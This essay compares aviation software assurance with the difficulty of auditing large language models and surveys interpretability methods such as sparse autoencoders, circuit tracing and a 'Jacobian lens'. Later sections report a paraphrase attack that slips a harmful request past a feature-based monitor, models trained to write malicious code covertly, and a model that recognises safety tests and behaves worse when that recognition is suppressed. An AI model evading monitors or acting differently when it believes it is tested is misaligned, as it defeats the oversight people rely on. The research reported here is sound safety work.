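# Transparency and auditability of large language models as a condition for assuring their outputs

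## Assurance, traceability and audit in ordinary software

A large language model is a computer program that produces text using a calculation that an automatic training process worked out from enormous quantities of existing text, rather than one its developers wrote by hand. Hospitals, banks and manufacturers use such programs or want to, sometimes for work in which a wrong output could injure someone or lose a great deal of money. Engineers have long had to show beforehand, with evidence an outsider can check, that ordinary software in such places does what it should. People disagree about whether anyone can do the same for a language model, and about how much of the model they would have to see. The practice for ordinary software is the natural starting point for these questions.

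Transparency, auditability and assurance mean different things, though people blur them in everyday speech. Transparency means that information is available about how a model or system was built, how it works inside and how people use it. Auditability means that an independent party can check claims about a system against evidence. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence and argument, that a system meets stated requirements in a stated use.

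Suppose a bank publishes the source code of the program that scores its loan applications, but keeps no log of which version ran on which day. The program is transparent, but outsiders cannot check the bank's claim that it scored last March's applicants by the published rule, so on that point the program is not auditable. A second bank publishes nothing but gives its auditors everything, and they discover that nobody tested a third of the requirements. This program is auditable without being transparent to the public, but the audit provides no assurance because the untested requirements are a good reason for concern.

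Some systems can be assured without inspecting their internals, though this is rarer. A simple pressure sensor might have 4,096 possible readings, and a test rig can try every one and compare the output with the correct value. DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for airliner software, allows for this. The *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a US Federal Aviation Administration guide for its engineers, lists exhaustive input testing among the standard's alternative methods. The only thing the buyer needs to know about the sensor's internals is that its output depends on the current reading and not on earlier ones.

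### Verification, validation and traceability

Confidence that a system meets its requirements is of little use if the requirements are wrong. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification and the system serve the user's real need. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished the two with a pair of questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives in the first person as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

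In a hypothetical example, a cockpit device warns pilots when the aircraft drifts from the altitude they have selected. The specification requires a warning at 300 feet of drift, and the device warns at 300 feet, so it passes verification. If pilots in crowded airspace need the warning at 200 feet, the device fails validation, and testing against the specification cannot reveal that failure.

Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study that reconstructed the reasoning implicit in DO-178C, point out that software can satisfy its requirements perfectly and still fail to perform its intended function if those requirements do not properly capture what the wider system needs. The accident record as of 2015 supports this. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, reported that investigators had traced some serious airplane incidents to faulty requirements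 for systems that software implements, but none to faulty software.

Traceability is the ability to follow links in both directions between a need, a requirement, a component, a test, its result and an output in use. Maintaining these links takes laborious record-keeping. NASA's traceability rule, *SWE-052*, requires project managers on the agency's three highest classes of software to maintain links from higher-level requirements to software requirements, from software requirements to the design, and from the design to the code. They must also link each software requirement to the hazards it relates to, the tests that check it and any recorded defects.

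For the altitude device, the downward path starts with the need to keep pilots from unknowingly entering another aircraft's path. It continues through a system requirement (warn at 300 feet) and a software requirement (switch on the warning signal within half a second of the drift exceeding 300 feet) to a function in the code. The software requirement is also linked to a test that simulates drifts of 299, 300 and 301 feet, and to the recorded result of that test on a specific version of the program. The upward path can start at any point, so an engineer who finds a line comparing some quantity with 300 can follow the links back to learn why the line exists. If somebody proposes changing the 300 to 200, she can use the same links to find what to re-examine and retest.

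Missing links between requirements, code and tests can also point to problems. A requirement with no code behind it suggests a missing function, and a requirement with no test has not been checked. Code with no requirement is more troubling because it may do something nobody asked for. In an aircraft, a pilot could first encounter such an undocumented feature during an emergency. NASA calls a design or code element without a parent an "orphan", and its guidance is that the project team and the assurance staff decide together whether the orphan is necessary. If it is, they write the missing requirement; otherwise, the sensible course is to remove it.

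Some requirements are legitimate even though they don't trace to a higher-level requirement. The programmers of the altitude device might decide that the drift must exceed 300 feet in two successive measurements, so that a single faulty reading does not set off the alarm. No system-level requirement calls for the second measurement, and it delays the warning slightly. Aviation engineers call such an addition a derived requirement. Holloway and Graydon explain that under DO-178C, the software developers must pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

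### How an aircraft program earns approval

DO-178C is the current edition of a document first issued in 1982 by RTCA, an American body that drafts aviation guidance. It consists mainly of objectives and leaves the choice of method largely to the manufacturer. System engineers and safety analysts outside the software team first decide what a function must do and how bad its failure could be. This determines the software's level, from A, where a failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level determines how much evidence is required. Rushby counts 71 objectives for the most critical software; the previous edition had 66 at level A and 28 at level D.

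The software team then turns the system requirements into software requirements, usually in two layers. George Romanski, an engineer at the verification company Verocel, describes both layers in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. High-level requirements specify what the software should do at its boundaries with the rest of the system. Low-level requirements add enough detail for a programmer to write code directly from them.

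DO-178C lists seven objectives for reviewers comparing the high-level software requirements with the system requirements. In Rushby's reconstruction, the logical argument depends on two of them. The software requirements must correctly include everything in the system requirements, and they must include nothing that the system requirements do not call for. When Rushby tried to write the argument down, he noticed that the traceability objective's title and explanation run in opposite directions, which had apparently troubled nobody before. The other five objectives, such as consistency and testability, raise confidence that the reviewers have judged the first two properly. One of the five, compatibility with the computer that will run the program, can have serious practical consequences. Rushby recalls a project on the Space Shuttle's steering jets in which the requirements contained three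 nested loops. Many months passed before the team realised that the Shuttle's old computers could not execute them in the few milliseconds available.

A compiler translates source code into the object code that the processor executes. At DO-178C level A, someone must separately verify any instructions the compiler adds that do not correspond to the source code. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) presents a tool for tracing source code to object code. Its makers developed it for an Airbus control system because earlier tools gave little help.

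Testers derive the tests from the requirements, because tests derived from the code would be likely to confirm only that the code behaves as written. Some tests use normal inputs and others use abnormal ones, to check that the program handles both. Engineers then measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests exercised, to help judge whether the tests are adequate and find where they need refining. If no test reached a section of code, a test or a requirement may be missing. The section may also be dead code, which no requirement calls for, or code that the designers disabled in flight, such as a maintenance routine.

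The required test coverage depends on the level, according to LDRA, a vendor of testing tools. Suppose the altitude warning sounds when the drift exceeds 300 feet and the landing gear is up. Level C requires tests to execute every statement, and one test with both conditions true does this. Level B also requires the decision to go both ways, so it needs a second test in which the warning stays silent. Level A also requires evidence that each condition independently affects the outcome, which takes three tests: both conditions true, only the first false, and only the second false.

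Throughout development, the team tracks every version of its documents and programs so that each test result can be traced to a specific build. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it, and the FAA conducts its own reviews at several stages.

Airliners are extremely safe, but it is less certain than it looks that the aviation assurance chain makes them so. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C often gives no reason why meeting a set of objectives should be enough to establish the conclusion. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway observe that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software "work", or even what that would mean. The aviation chain is a benchmark with a good history, but it has not been proven to produce safety, and a new technology's failure to fit it does not show that the technology is unsafe.

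### What a language model is

A large language model is a neural network, in effect an enormous arithmetic formula whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer first trains the network on a vast body of text. At each point in the text, the network predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. In later training, people write or rank sample answers, automatic graders score attempts at tasks such as programming, and further adjustments make the preferred kind of answer more likely. To respond to a request, the finished model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, often partly at random, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

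The word "model" covers only the weights and this computation. A nurse or a loan officer uses a system, which consists of the model, the operator's standing instructions, the documents that a search component fetches for the model, the tools it can call, the filters on inputs and outputs, the settings, and any person who reviews the result. The configuration is the exact combination in force at a given time. An operator can change the outputs by rewriting the instructions or swapping the document collection, without changing the weights.

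In the altitude device, the line of code containing the number 300 is linked to the written requirement it implements. A language model has no equivalent. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by the aircraft industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how this traceability is lost in neural networks in general. The intended behaviour emerges from training instead of from written requirements, and people cannot interpret the weights, so it is hard to link requirements directly to their implementation. Coverage also loses its meaning, because every input exercises the whole network to some degree and a single test can score 100%. The paper adds that the outputs are not random and that similar inputs produce consistent results. In a language model, the element of chance in picking tokens weakens this consistency somewhat.

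A tester also cannot try every possible input to a language model, as they could with the pressure sensor. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10 to the power 47 possible inputs of only ten tokens.

### Two forms of the claim

The claim that assurance requires transparency has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, nobody can assure a language model's outputs without understanding how the model produces them. In the weak form, nobody can do so without enough access and records to check the developer's and operator's claims. One sound case of assurance by other means, such as testing or checks on each output, would refute the strong form. The weak form is much harder to refute, because somebody would have to show that confidence can be justified when only the interested party can examine the grounds for it.

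The history of ordinary software does not settle which of the two conditions assurance requires, because they usually occur together. A reviewer working under DO-178C has the records and can also read the code, so good safety results do not show which of the two produced them. A few cases separate the two conditions, and they favour the weak form. Nobody needs to understand the inside of the exhaustively tested sensor, and certification engineers accept the output of a compiler they do not trust because they can check it against the source code. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins Aerospace and the FAA also agreed on a means of compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes, after Collins had documented its design, training data and test results. But that network only advises, at level D, and the pilot decides. The sensor has few inputs, and the compiler's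 output can be checked against an exact source, but neither is true of a language model that drafts a discharge summary from a patient's notes.

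## Why large language models are hard to inspect

People may call a language model a "black box" for any of several reasons. Its developer may keep it secret, nobody wrote down its behaviour, its internal representations of concepts overlap, it accepts more inputs than anyone could try, and operators keep changing the system around it. These difficulties need different remedies. If every company involved published everything it had, the secrecy would end and outsiders could at least identify the configuration in use. The other difficulties would remain, although researchers could work on them more easily.

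### Behaviour without a written requirement

A language model's file of weights contains billions of numbers such as 0.0132 and −0.0071. Unlike the 300 in the altitude device's code, none of them comes from a written requirement. The program that runs the network is short and no more informative, because the same program could run a model that gives good medical advice or one that gives terrible advice.

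Developers can write down how they want a model to behave and train it towards that description. This gives testers a requirement to test against, but they still cannot identify the part of the model that implements it. For example, training a model never to state a dose without its unit makes the error rarer but does not create a component that prevents it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a comparison of aviation certification with AI governance, quotes an earlier aviation study's description of the problem: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." Publishing the weights and training code would not let testers trace a requirement to its implementation, because the developer cannot do so either.

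Aviation engineers studied this problem in machine learning generally before language models were widely used. In 2019 two bodies that write aviation standards, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, formed a joint committee. It published a statement of concerns in April 2021, numbered AIR6988 by SAE and ER-022 by EUROCAE. The SAE edition, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examines whether existing standards for aircraft and ground systems are compatible with the usual way of developing machine learning.

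The committee later summarised the incompatibilities in a presentation to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Existing standards assume that engineers build from knowledge, expressed as requirements and models, while machine learning builds from data. They also assume that people design software for other people to understand and audit, but people cannot directly understand the complex design of a trained model. Finally, they expect source code to be traceable to functional requirements, but in machine learning a machine develops the low-level design, which engineers cannot trace directly to the function's purpose.

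Building a model from data also makes it unclear what counts as the specification. In their talk *EUROCAE WG114*, Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021), three of the committee's leading members, asked how far datasets may contribute to the specification. Suppose a hospital trains a model on old discharge summaries that often omit allergies. If the examples are the specification, a summary that omits a patient's allergies is correct. The hospital needs a requirement that does not come from the examples to call that summary wrong.

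Accounts differ on how strong the committee's conclusion was. Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reported that existing standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own, which leaves room for using them alongside other methods. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) supports the milder reading. Its developers went through the DO-178C objectives one by one for a neural network that recognises runway signs, aiming at level C. They found no significant departure from ordinary practice in installing the finished network on its target computer. However, they had trouble with traceability and coverage, because they could not practically identify the network's derived requirements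 and found no relevant way to measure test coverage of the low-level requirements.

The 2025 draft of the committee's follow-up standard covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before deployment. It excludes the two most critical software levels. The committee left reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use in the later training of language models, to a second edition. In 2021 Gabreau and colleagues expected the first edition in 2022, but in 2026 *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gave the target as December 2026. The gap is evidently hard to close even for networks far simpler than a language model.

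### Concepts that share units

A neural network works in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each of its units, or neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that units in large language models rarely correspond to single concepts, and that many respond to several unrelated things. This makes inspection much harder, because an inspector usually can't look up a "patient is allergic" unit and see whether it was active.

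One explanation researchers have explored is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. The network represents each feature as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across the units, instead of using a separate unit for each one. Two units can represent two features at right angles without mixing them up, but a third feature has to overlap with at least one of them.

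Suppose a layer with two units has to store three features: the text is in French, it mentions a dog, and it cites a law. The fairest arrangement spaces their directions 120 degrees apart:

- French: (1, 0)
- dog: (−0.5, 0.866)
- law: (−0.5, −0.866)

The network reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the layer's state with that feature's direction, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A French text with no dog and no law puts the layer in the state (1, 0). The reading for French is correctly 1. The reading for dog is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.866 = −0.5, and the reading for law is also −0.5, although both should be 0. These false readings are called interference. The ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes the interference in this case. It works less well when several features are active together.

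| Features present | State of the two units | Readings for French, dog, law | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and dog | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two of the three features are present, each appears at half strength. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the layer is in the same state as when none is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that no method of reading the layer can distinguish all three features being equally active from none being present. An inspector who studied the units separately would also struggle, because the first unit responds to all three features and has no sensible label.

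A unit can respond to several concepts even without superposition. For example, two features can lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two units, so that both units respond to both features. The features don't interfere with each other, and rotating the coordinates recovers them exactly.

A network gains nothing from superposition if all its features are usually active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two units and then reconstruct them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Rare features are seldom active together, so the benefit of storing more of them outweighs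 the occasional error. Most things that text can describe are rare in this sense. For example, few sentences mention a dog or cite a law.

The overlaps can be much smaller in a real model. According to a formula given by Shi and colleagues, if a layer of 4,000 units has 40,000 features, at least one pair must overlap by about 0.015, compared with 0.5 in the two-unit example. But each feature may overlap slightly with thousands of others. Nobody has a list of a trained model's features. Elhage and colleagues also cautioned that it was very unclear how far their results extend to real networks.

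Studying superposition in a particular model requires its weights or the numbers its layers produce, so secrecy can make the work impossible. Even with this access, an inspector sees the states of the units but still has to estimate the directions of the features. Existing methods do this with partial success.

### More inputs than anyone can try

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens and about 10⁴⁷⁰ of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. A machine that had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10²⁷. Most of the possible inputs are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ inputs of 100 tokens.

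Software can be tested without trying every possible input. An aircraft program with two 32-bit inputs has about 18 billion billion input combinations, too many to try them all. Testers of the altitude device can test just 299, 300 and 301 feet because the code compares the drift with 300 and treats all larger values alike. A language model has no such boundaries to guide testers. After checking one phrasing of a question about a drug dose, a tester cannot identify anything in the model that guarantees the same answer to another phrasing. The tests are only a sample of the model's behavior, and that sample is unrepresentative if the model behaves differently when its input looks like a test.

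Like the pressure sensor, some neural networks have few enough inputs to test exhaustively. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a network that replaces tables of correct decisions. Its developers divide the inputs into a finite grid, run the network on every point, compare each answer with the table and store every deviation. Nobody could draw up such a grid or table for a model that summarises patients' notes.

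Mathematical proof can sometimes cover a whole range of inputs without testing each one. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes how researchers proved exact safety properties of a network for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but reports that such methods are infeasible for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Methods that accept looser, approximate bounds can handle larger networks, but none close to the size of a leading language model. The exact methods also require the model's full architecture and weights, so outsiders cannot use them on a model whose details are secret. Disclosure therefore allows more kinds of checking and helps testers search for inputs that cause failures, but it does not reduce the number of possible inputs.

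### A configuration that keeps changing

An inspector's findings apply only to the configuration tested. For example, a hospital might use a system that drafts discharge summaries under the instruction "list all current medicines". If someone changes this to "list the important medicines" to make the summaries shorter, the system may leave out a drug that it used to include. A new model version from the supplier or a revised drug guide in the document collection could cause similar errors. Three model versions, five sets of instructions, four document collections and two filter settings make 120 configurations, and an inspector who tests one can conclude little for certain about the other 119.

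Aviation regulators try to control changes to the models they certify. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's first approvals will focus on models that do not change after deployment. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance calls for an impact analysis after any change to the hardware or software that runs the model, and earlier certification does not automatically carry over. Users of a commercial language model, however, often cannot tell whether anything has changed. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on where training data comes from, describes a grey zone around the model, where an operator may or may not process a request before it reaches the model and filter the answer afterwards.

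Disclosing a system's configuration helps auditors more than disclosing its weights or inputs. If a supplier states which version, instructions and filters are in use, an auditor can match a test result to the configuration that produced it. The effect of the next change is still hard to predict, and even a fixed configuration can give different outputs for the same input.

### Secrecy, and a model without it

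Hohensinner and colleagues report that the large developers keep the origins of their data and their training processes secret, mainly for commercial reasons. Some release the weights but not the data. The researchers also note that developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. If the developer of the older model never disclosed its sources, the developer of the newer one cannot establish the origin of the data it inherits, and so could not disclose it even if it wanted to.

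The remaining information is split among the organizations in the supply chain. The hospital may buy its summary system from a software firm, which rents the model from a developer through a cloud company. The firm knows the model's instructions, the developer knows how it trained the model, the cloud company knows which machines ran it, and the hospital has the patient's notes. None of them can explain a bad summary from its own records alone, and a promise of openness from only the developer would not make most of the chain any more open.

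The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, publishes the weights of its OLMo models together with the training data, the code and snapshots taken during training. Outsiders can therefore check whether a particular document was in the data, compare a model before and after a stage of training or, with enough computing power, repeat the training. This makes OLMo models easier to audit than closed models, on which outsiders cannot make these checks.

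If OLMo leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary, the published files contain every number in the calculation but no explanation of the omission. The weights do not link back to the training text by default, and the text is too long for anyone to read. Another public dataset, FineWeb, contains up to 15 trillion tokens. One person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 85,000 years to finish it. Developers of closed models have much the same problem with their own products. Elhage and most of his colleagues worked at Anthropic, which had full access to its own language models, but they turned to toy networks because units in real ones were so hard to interpret.

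OLMo's openness is also limited to the model itself. If a hospital builds a system on OLMo without recording the instructions and documents the system uses, an auditor may be able to read everything about how the Allen Institute trained the model but still be unable to check which configuration produced last March's summaries.

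## Reading the model's internal computation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate the numbers inside a model into statements such as "the note mentions a penicillin allergy". They look for the concepts a network represents and the steps by which some concepts lead to others. If they succeed, auditing a language model will be more like reviewing source code under DO-178C.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, asks whether understanding how models work makes them safer. It describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. Much of the work on closing this gap begins by separating the features that overlap in a layer.

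### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to unpack a layer's state into separate features. It has many more features than the layer has units, but only a few are active at once. If h is the layer's state, z is the list of feature strengths and ĥ is the reconstructed state, the usual formulas are:

- encoder: z = φ(W_enc · h + b_enc)
- decoder: ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec
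- loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|

The encoder multiplies the state by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and applies φ, a function such as the ReLU that sets negative values to zero. The decoder has one direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by that feature's strength, then adds up the results and another offset. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss. The first term of the loss is the squared difference between the real state and the decoder's reconstruction, which penalizes lost information. The second term, the sparsity penalty, adds to the loss for every active feature. Researchers choose λ, the weight on this penalty, and a larger value gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

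The two-unit layer that stored French, dog and law as directions 120 degrees apart shows why the penalty is necessary. A French text that mentions a dog puts the layer in the state (0.5, 0.866). The strengths (1, 1, 0) reconstruct this state exactly, but so do (2, 2, 1), because the three directions cancel when added in equal amounts. The first term of the loss is therefore the same for both lists. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first list and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the first, which leaves out law.

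The penalty also distorts the readings. If only French is present, at strength 1, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder outputs 0.95. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, describes several designs that choose the active features differently. One of them, TopK, keeps a fixed number of features for each input.

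The autoencoder's features come without labels, so a researcher or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes one. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the label as a hypothesis, and consider it weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples. A better test is whether the label predicts when the feature will be active in new texts, including texts that almost fit the label. For example, a feature labelled "drug allergy" should stay inactive on a note about a drug's ordinary side effects.

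Even a well-tested label can mislead an auditor when the feature is inactive. A general feature is sometimes inactive on cases that a more specialised feature covers, so a feature for American cities can exclude New York and Los Angeles. Similarly, a "drug allergy" feature might be inactive on a note about a penicillin allergy because penicillin allergies have their own feature. The model would still represent the allergy, but an auditor who checked only the general feature would miss it.

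### Tracing the steps to one output

A list of active features does not show which of them led to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), published by Anthropic, describes a method for identifying them. The method relies on the two main parts of each layer in a language model. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information at each position and contains the units that are hard to label.

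The first step is to replace the MLPs with something more readable. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates a step of the computation where an autoencoder only describes a state. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and all later ones:

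- feature strengths at layer ℓ: a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ)
- imitated MLP output at layer ℓ: ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,k→ℓ · a_k, summed over layers k up to ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the model's state, and the JumpReLU sets every reading below a threshold to zero. Training again minimises reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features.

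On a smaller 18-layer research model, the version with replaced MLPs chose the same next token as the original in only 50% of test cases, after the researchers excluded easy cases in which the original was more than 80% confident. They therefore correct the replacement for each prompt they study by adding the difference between the real and imitated outputs back in as "error nodes" and copying the original's attention patterns. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two reach the output in the same way.

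The second step is to calculate which features influence which others. A source feature's influence on a target is the source's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them, and the target's input is the sum of these influences. Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 2 and connects with weight 0.6 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", while a "say a capital" feature has strength 1.5 and connects to it with weight 0.4. They contribute 1.2 and 0.6, for a total of 1.8. If the Austin feature's threshold is 1, it becomes active. Without the Texas feature, its input would be only 0.6 and it would stay inactive. The researchers make this calculation for every pair of active features and draw the result as an attribution graph.

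Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the third step is to prune it. An algorithm removes nodes and connections that have little direct or indirect influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so a person groups related features by hand to make it readable.

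So far the researchers have studied only the replacement model. In the last step, they suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model while it runs, and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the answer from similar sentences, or worked out the state first and then the capital.

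The graph contained a two-step path from Dallas to Austin. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features then activated features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well.

The researchers then tested the path in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. The researchers also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated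 the California features in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is good evidence because we would not expect its result if the model had only memorised "Dallas, Austin", but it tests only one sentence. Lindsey and colleagues warn that some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is trivial, because their intervention method guarantees certain effects on intermediate features. They give most weight to changes in the model's output.

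### The prompts that resist explanation

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. This is a rough judgement by the people who built the tool, and their published examples come from the successes. They say that even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One large gap in the method is that it copies attention patterns without explaining them. A graph can therefore show that information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which was active on the correct answer. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which is what an auditor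 would want to know.

Reconstruction error also hides parts of the computation. The largest Haiku transcoder had a normalised error of about 22%, and the error nodes that make up the difference have no interpretation and no inputs to trace. The model refused a request in scrambled spelling for malicious software, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This is a problem for auditors, who often most need to understand unusual inputs. Shi and colleagues found a similar weakness in published circuits built from sparse features. The circuits that people had interpreted reached a faithfulness score of only 0.21, and removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

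Each graph also covers a single prompt. The fixed weights between a transcoder's features in principle describe every prompt at once, but many of the large weights connect features that are never active together and so have no effect. By default, a graph also omits inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can be the whole explanation for an output. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active unless a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model invented a fact about somebody, researchers would have to think to ask why these features were inactive.

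Finally, the replacement may work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew in later layers.

Other groups have adopted the method since 2025. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and building the graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model that processes images as well as text. Outsiders who can get a model's weights can therefore try such analyses without the developer's help. But human experts still derive the final circuit from the graph, so two auditors could reach different explanations from the same graph.

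### Disputes over what features show

Critics have questioned whether sparse autoencoders are better than simpler tools. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark that tests whether researchers can make a model answer in a chosen language by adjusting its internal state. Adjusting the state directly scored 84.5, while adjusting it through autoencoder features scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues reply that the two methods worked at different layers, so the comparison does not show that the autoencoder caused the lower score. They add that a vocabulary of features can help researchers explore a model before they have decided which concept to look for. This defence applies better to an auditor searching for unexpected behaviour than to one checking for a known concept.

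A harder problem is that interventions, supposedly the strongest evidence, can mislead. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers changed a model's answer by editing its internal state along a chosen direction. The direction mixed two components. One varied with the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed a signal from the first to the second, so it changed the answer through a route the model did not usually use. Interventions can also miss a feature that the model does use, because suppressing it may change nothing if another pathway does the same job.

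The survey calls for different evidence for different claims. A feature may be useful for steering a model even if its explanation is wrong. To claim that a mechanism produced an output, researchers should also rule out other pathways and separate the effect of their edit from damage caused by poor reconstruction. The California swap meets part of this standard because the researchers used features they had identified from an ordinary prompt and predicted a specific answer.

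Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined whether a model's features stay the same when its input is reworded. In their example, a monitor reads the features for a request about cultivating a pathogen and blocks it. After a synonym substitution, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the same monitor allows the request. They measured the effect in five families of small open-weight models by comparing the 20 strongest features before and after a paraphrase. For a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, changing one word to a synonym left an average overlap of 0.37, equivalent to keeping about 11 of the 20 features. A full rewording left 0.13, or about five features. For Gemma 2 2B, overlap was much higher, at 0.78 after a synonym change and 0.54 after a full rewording.

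Such an attack finds one bad paraphrase but cannot rule out worse ones. Ladner and Althoff therefore used formal verification. Their method calculates a region guaranteed to contain every state in a set of variations, then proves a limit on the autoencoder's or transcoder's error throughout that region. In GPT-2, the error grew so large in the later layers that they doubt the features allow meaningful interpretation.

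As a partial remedy, they also trained the GPT-2 autoencoder at one layer with verification in mind, which lowered the proven limit on its error by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature would survive every variation in the set. They attribute this partly to the model, which changed its own next-token prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. If a model processes two phrasings differently, a faithful tool should show different features. The method also checks each layer separately, because the verifiers cannot yet handle a whole language model.

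### Reading unspoken words

A newer technique dispenses with trained replacement networks. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, under the name of the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the state there alters the model's final state at the same and later positions in the text. They average the result over a thousand prompts:

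- J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ
- word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

The matrix J_ℓ stands in for all the remaining layers. W_U, the model's own last step, converts a final state into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the state tends to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, it showed that the model had detected a bug in code it was reading. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers suppressed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had not before. An auditor could use these readings to judge whether a good test result depended on the model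 recognizing that it was being tested.

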